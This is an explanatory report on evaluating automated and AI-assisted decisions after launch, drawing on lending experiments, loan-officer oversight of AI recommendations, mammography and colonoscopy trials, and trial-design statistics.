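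Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. They describe a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms hire one person each. Each firm can do better by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own method, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both firms had kept their own methods, because independent judgments together contain more information. Each firm would correctly find that the algorithm beats its human baseline, but the market as a whole would still lose. Averaging many firms' algorithms into a single score could recover the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible.

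## Trials and comparisons after launch

A lender can avoid much of the work of reconstructing missing outcomes by running its old and new processes side by side and randomly assigning applications to them. Both processes then get about the same mix of applicants, even on characteristics nobody recorded. The lender still won't learn which refused applicants would have repaid, but as in the Dane County bail trial, comparing the two groups can show which process wrongly refused more applicants.

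### What random assignment leaves open

Researchers first have to decide what to randomize. Tossing a coin for each application gives the most precise comparison. But officers who see a system's advice in some cases may carry its lessons over to the rest. Randomizing officers instead of applications prevents this, but it makes the trial less precise, because decisions by one officer tend to resemble each other. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of cases by

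design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per officer and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between officers. If 20 officers decide 100 cases each and *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 2,000 cases are worth about 336 independent ones.

Hospitals can also introduce a system at different sites in a random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes one from acute stroke care. That trial involved only four stroke centers, so an unusual event at one could strongly affect the result.

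Cases in a trial can affect each other even if different people decide them. For example, if a system marks more scans as urgent, scans in the comparison group wait longer, and that delay makes the system look better. This advantage would disappear once the hospital used the system for every scan.

Important outcomes can take years to appear, so researchers often measure quicker ones instead. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that most measured short-term performance on a task. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four defined success by what happened to patients.

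Finally, researchers have to choose what the trial will test. A superiority trial tests whether the new process is better than the old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. In the invented results below, the margin is 2 percentage points.

| System's error rate minus the staff's (95% confidence interval) | Better than the staff? | "No worse" than the staff? |
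|---|---|---|
| −2 points (−3 to −1) | Yes | Yes |
| 0 points (−1.5 to +1.5) | Not shown | Yes |
| +1 point (+0.5 to +1.5) | No, it is worse | Yes |
| −1 point (−5 to +3) | Not shown | Not shown |

The system in the third row makes more errors than the staff and still passes. That may be acceptable if it saves enough time or money, but readers need to know the margin to judge. Carelessness has opposite effects in the two kinds of trial. If staff ignore a system's advice in half the cases, the measured difference shrinks, which makes it harder to show that a good system is superior and easier for a bad one to pass as no worse.

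### The auto-lending experiment

Few companies have spent years randomly assigning real decisions to either people or software. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies one that did, a large US auto lender. The lender buys loans from car dealers, mostly loans to people with weak credit records. A dealer sends a customer's application to several lenders at once, each lender may offer terms, and the dealer picks an offer.

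Starting in 2013, the company sent each application to either its automated system or a human underwriter, with a 50% chance of each. At a Federal Reserve conference in 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported that about 2 million applications had led to about 140,000 loans.

The automated system was fairly simple. According to the appendix to Jansen and colleagues, it put risk factors such as income and credit score into a regression equation the lender had estimated. Human underwriters used guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers and set interest rates to match.

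| | Human underwriters | Difference for the automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per dollar invested | 26.4 cents | +2.7 cents (10.2% higher) |
| Share of loans that defaulted | About 23.5% | −1.6 points (6.8% lower) |
| Interest rate | About 19% | +0.44 points |

Profit here means the present value of everything the lender collected, minus what it paid for the loan. Most of the loans had not reached the end of their term, so the researchers predicted some of the payments. But profit was also 2.5 cents higher on the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed, so the result does not depend on the predictions.

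Human underwriters and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the system's stayed fairly stable. The difference between them was also large just below a limit in the lender's rules. High-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate. Underwriters approved many risky loans just under this limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. On loans in that range, the system's profit was 7.5 cents per dollar higher than theirs, and its loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years.

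In *Rise of the Machines*, a discussion of the study at another conference, Indarte (2021) questioned what had caused the gap. Underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed, so they had a reason to make loans that the lender would have been better off without. Complex loans may be easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' poor results on them reflect their incentives rather than their ability. If so, the lender could have achieved some of the gain by changing how it paid underwriters, without automation.

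Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants, to check that chance had given both sides similar applications. Such data would also help compare profit per application rather than profit per loan. The system charged more, so it may have lost more auctions. If both sides handled the same number of applications and the system lent over 9% less money than the underwriters, it would have earned less in total.

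Competition might also erode the gain. The experiment measured one lender's advantage from its system in a market where rivals might still be using people. Indarte asked whether the extra profit would last if those rivals adopted similar software.

Borrowers may see the result differently from the lender. Morse (2024) pointed out in *AI Innovation for Credit* that the system raised profits by more than it reduced defaults, and warned that lenders could use AI to charge each borrower the highest price they will accept. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because human underwriters had been offering low rates to win auctions. But some of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more, which counts as an improvement if decisions are scored by profit.

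### Underwriting in the pandemic

The auto-lending experiment covers a period without a large economic shock. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined what happened to automated underwriting when COVID-19 disrupted borrowers' jobs and incomes. No lender in the data had randomized, so Khoei looked for a rule that approximated randomization.

Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies automate more decisions for borrowers with higher credit scores, and the automated share jumps at certain scores. At Nissan it rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen it rises by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly identical, so a difference in their default rates may be due to how the lender decided their loans. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and they estimate the effect of automation by dividing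 the jump in defaults by the jump in automation. For example, if defaults rise by 0.8 percentage points where automation rises by 8, automating a loan adds 10 percentage points to its chance of default.

Khoei studied 179,968 new-car loans from 2018 to 2022, all to borrowers within 20 points of a cut-off. Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting did about equally well. This fits the auto-lending experiment, in which the two performed alike on low-risk loans. After the pandemic began, loans approved by the software defaulted more often than those approved by people.

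| Default within | Average for all loans in the sample | Increase for automated loans relative to human ones after the pandemic began |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 9.1 points |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 14.3 points |

The estimated increases are 5 to 12 times the average default rate, so their size is hard to believe. They apply only to borrowers whose loans the lender would have decided differently on the other side of a cut-off. The method divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation, which was only about 8 percentage points, so any error in the jump in defaults becomes about 12 times as large. The method would also fail if the lender changed something else at the same scores, such as the interest rate.

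The direction of the result has better support. In a separate comparison, Khoei found that lenders that automated everything did worse during the pandemic than lenders that used both automated and human decisions. The difference came mainly from borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car.

Human underwriters seem to have become more cautious. They approved smaller loans, shortened repayment periods and lent less relative to the car's value, while the software's terms did not adapt. Khoei suggests that people could also discount credit scores that payment relief had inflated, and anticipate layoffs in certain industries. Stricter lending lowers defaults even if a lender gets no better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The study does not count creditworthy people whom the underwriters turned away, and the software's loans carried higher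 interest rates that may have covered some of the losses. It is therefore good evidence that people adapted faster, but weaker evidence that they made better decisions overall.

### What loan officers add to AI recommendations

The auto lender's two processes worked separately, but many institutions have people decide after seeing a system's advice. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that has tried three ways of deciding on loans to small businesses. Loan officers decided until 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back to work alongside the system, because a new cap on interest rates had stopped the system from charging riskier borrowers more and the company wanted customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data.

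The system now uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For each loan approved in 2024, the researchers calculated the profit under the officer's terms and subtracted the profit they estimated the system's terms would have produced. On average, the officers added profit, mostly by changing the size of the loan. Their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

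| Circumstance | Associated change in the officer's contribution, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| The officer used information that is hard to record, such as family support for the business | About +0.2 to +0.5 points |
| The officer had a conflict of interest, such as a shared hometown or pressure to approve more loans | About −0.6 to −1.0 points |
| The officer distrusted the system or was probably tired | About −0.2 to −1.4 points |

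In July 2024, the company began to include the quality of officers' loans in their evaluations. After that, conflicts of interest did less damage and the officers' private information became more valuable, but distrust and fatigue did more harm.

These results are encouraging for human oversight, but the comparison is weaker than an experiment because nobody observed how the same borrowers would have repaid loans on the system's terms. The data also cover only approved loans, so they leave out the money the company lost when an officer refused a good customer against the system's advice. The company could collect the missing data by following the system's recommendation in a random sample of cases.

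Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Anna Costello and others with companies that let business customers pay later. All the companies received automated recommendations, and half got more freedom to depart from them. On average, credit risk fell more in the half with more freedom.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography is an older example of software that looked good in studies of people who used its advice. It marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration first approved it in 1998. Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

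Early studies were encouraging. In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on 12,860 screening mammograms that radiologists had read first without the software and then with it. The second look raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. This design favors the software, because radiologists can find more cancers on a second look but will rarely dismiss one they found on the first. In everyday use, a radiologist who expects the software's help may search less carefully from the start.

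In another early test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With the CAD software, they recognized 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. The software had marked at least one spot on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms. At that rate, radiologists in a screening program with 7 cancers per 1,000 women would have to dismiss marks on more than 800 healthy women's scans while looking for those 7.

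Large studies of routine practice followed once the software was widespread. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

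These radiologists were new to CAD and were using film, which may have affected the results. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) looked at about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Neither study was randomized, so the facilities that used CAD may have differed from the others. But among radiologists in the 2015 study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with it.

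Testing radiologists with the software on ordinary screening patients in 1998 could have revealed this before Medicare started paying. Radiologists often perform differently in a laboratory than in the clinic, and the tests that persuaded people had mostly measured the benefit of a second look.

### The Swedish screening trial

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. European guidelines call for two (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). A single reader helped by an automated system might therefore still do worse than the European process. The Swedish MASAI trial, which reported its full results in January 2026, compared a newer kind of AI with the two readers Swedish women normally get.

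The trial randomized nearly 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and showed radiologists any suspicious findings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read scans scored 10. About 90% of scans in this group needed only one reader, so scans averaged about 1.1 readings instead of 2, and the reading workload fell by about 44%.

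| Per 1,000 women | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its goal of showing that the new process was no worse for interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, but Sánchez gives a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that the software is unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than about a fifth, but not that it prevents them. There is strong evidence, however, that the software finds more cancers at screening.

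Random assignment gave both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Doctors diagnosed about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 6.76 in the comparison group, counting cancers found at screening or before the next screening. The comparison group must therefore have had about 1.2 more undiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women. Some of the extra cancers diagnosed in the software group would otherwise have shown up at later screenings, so the software found them early. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them is overdiagnosis. The software group's higher sensitivity partly reflects both kinds, because sensitivity was calculated using only diagnosed cancers.

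*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These features make widespread overdiagnosis less likely but don't rule it out. If the software mostly finds cancers earlier, the number found in the comparison group should catch up in later rounds of screening. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

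The study also tested only one arrangement of people and software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares it with two other prospective studies and advises against averaging their results, because the studies addressed different questions.

| Study | Usual process | New process | Cancers found, relative to the usual process |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Two radiologists | Software with one or two radiologists | 1.29 |
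| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Two radiologists | Software and one radiologist, reading separately | 1.04 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Two radiologists | Software alone | 0.98 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist | One radiologist with software | 1.14 |

A US clinic with one reader per scan resembles the Korean program more than the Swedish one. It has no second reading to eliminate, so it should not expect a 44% cut in workload.

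### When the baseline moves

A trial compares two processes at one time, and both can change after launch. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* summarizes a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera, and software can highlight adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Before four Polish centers introduced the software, their doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. After the centers began using it for some patients, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

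Suppose doctors using the software found adenomas in 26% of patients. A hospital would report a gain of nearly 4 percentage points if it compared that rate with the rate for its unaided doctors after launch, but a loss of more than 2 points if it compared it with its own rate before launch.

The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw the drop at several centers and in most of the doctors. But the study compared two periods and was not randomized. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

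A Norwegian trial points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in each period.

| | Before | With the software | After |
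|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterward than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did worse at the end than at the start, as did three of the six experienced doctors. Effects on beginners may differ. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software later did better without it.

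A hospital can detect a change like the Polish one only if it measures its doctors' unaided performance before launch. After launch, it can switch the software off for a random sample of patients and track how often doctors find adenomas without it. It also needs a comparison group of doctors who don't have the software yet, because a drop in both groups would suggest that workload or a change in patients is responsible.

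A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. With 100 per period from a single doctor, a difference of 6 points could easily be chance, so the hospital can monitor a department this way but not an individual doctor.

Human performance is especially hard to track in cancer screening because few of the women screened have cancer. If a program kept 2,000 women a year on the old process, radiologists would find only about ten cancers among them, too few to detect a change in their performance. Regularly testing radiologists on old scans with many known cancers would be more informative, even though they behave somewhat differently in tests.

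Software also changes after a trial. The Swedish trial used version 1.7. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same Norwegian mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That is an improvement, but the top score also decides which scans get a second reader, so a clinic that installs the update is no longer running the process the trial tested. It should rerun old scans to see how many would change groups.

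Lenders get feedback more slowly, because defaults take months or years. In Khoei's sample, only 0.3% of loans defaulted within a year, so a lender watching defaults would have noticed the software's problems late. It could check sooner whether the applicants' data had changed, such as a sudden rise in credit scores during a recession, and how often its underwriters would disagree with the software on a random sample of applications. It also needs enough underwriters to act on what it finds. Khoei found that lenders using both software and underwriters shifted only slightly more loans to underwriters during the pandemic, because the underwriters were already busy and new ones took time to hire.
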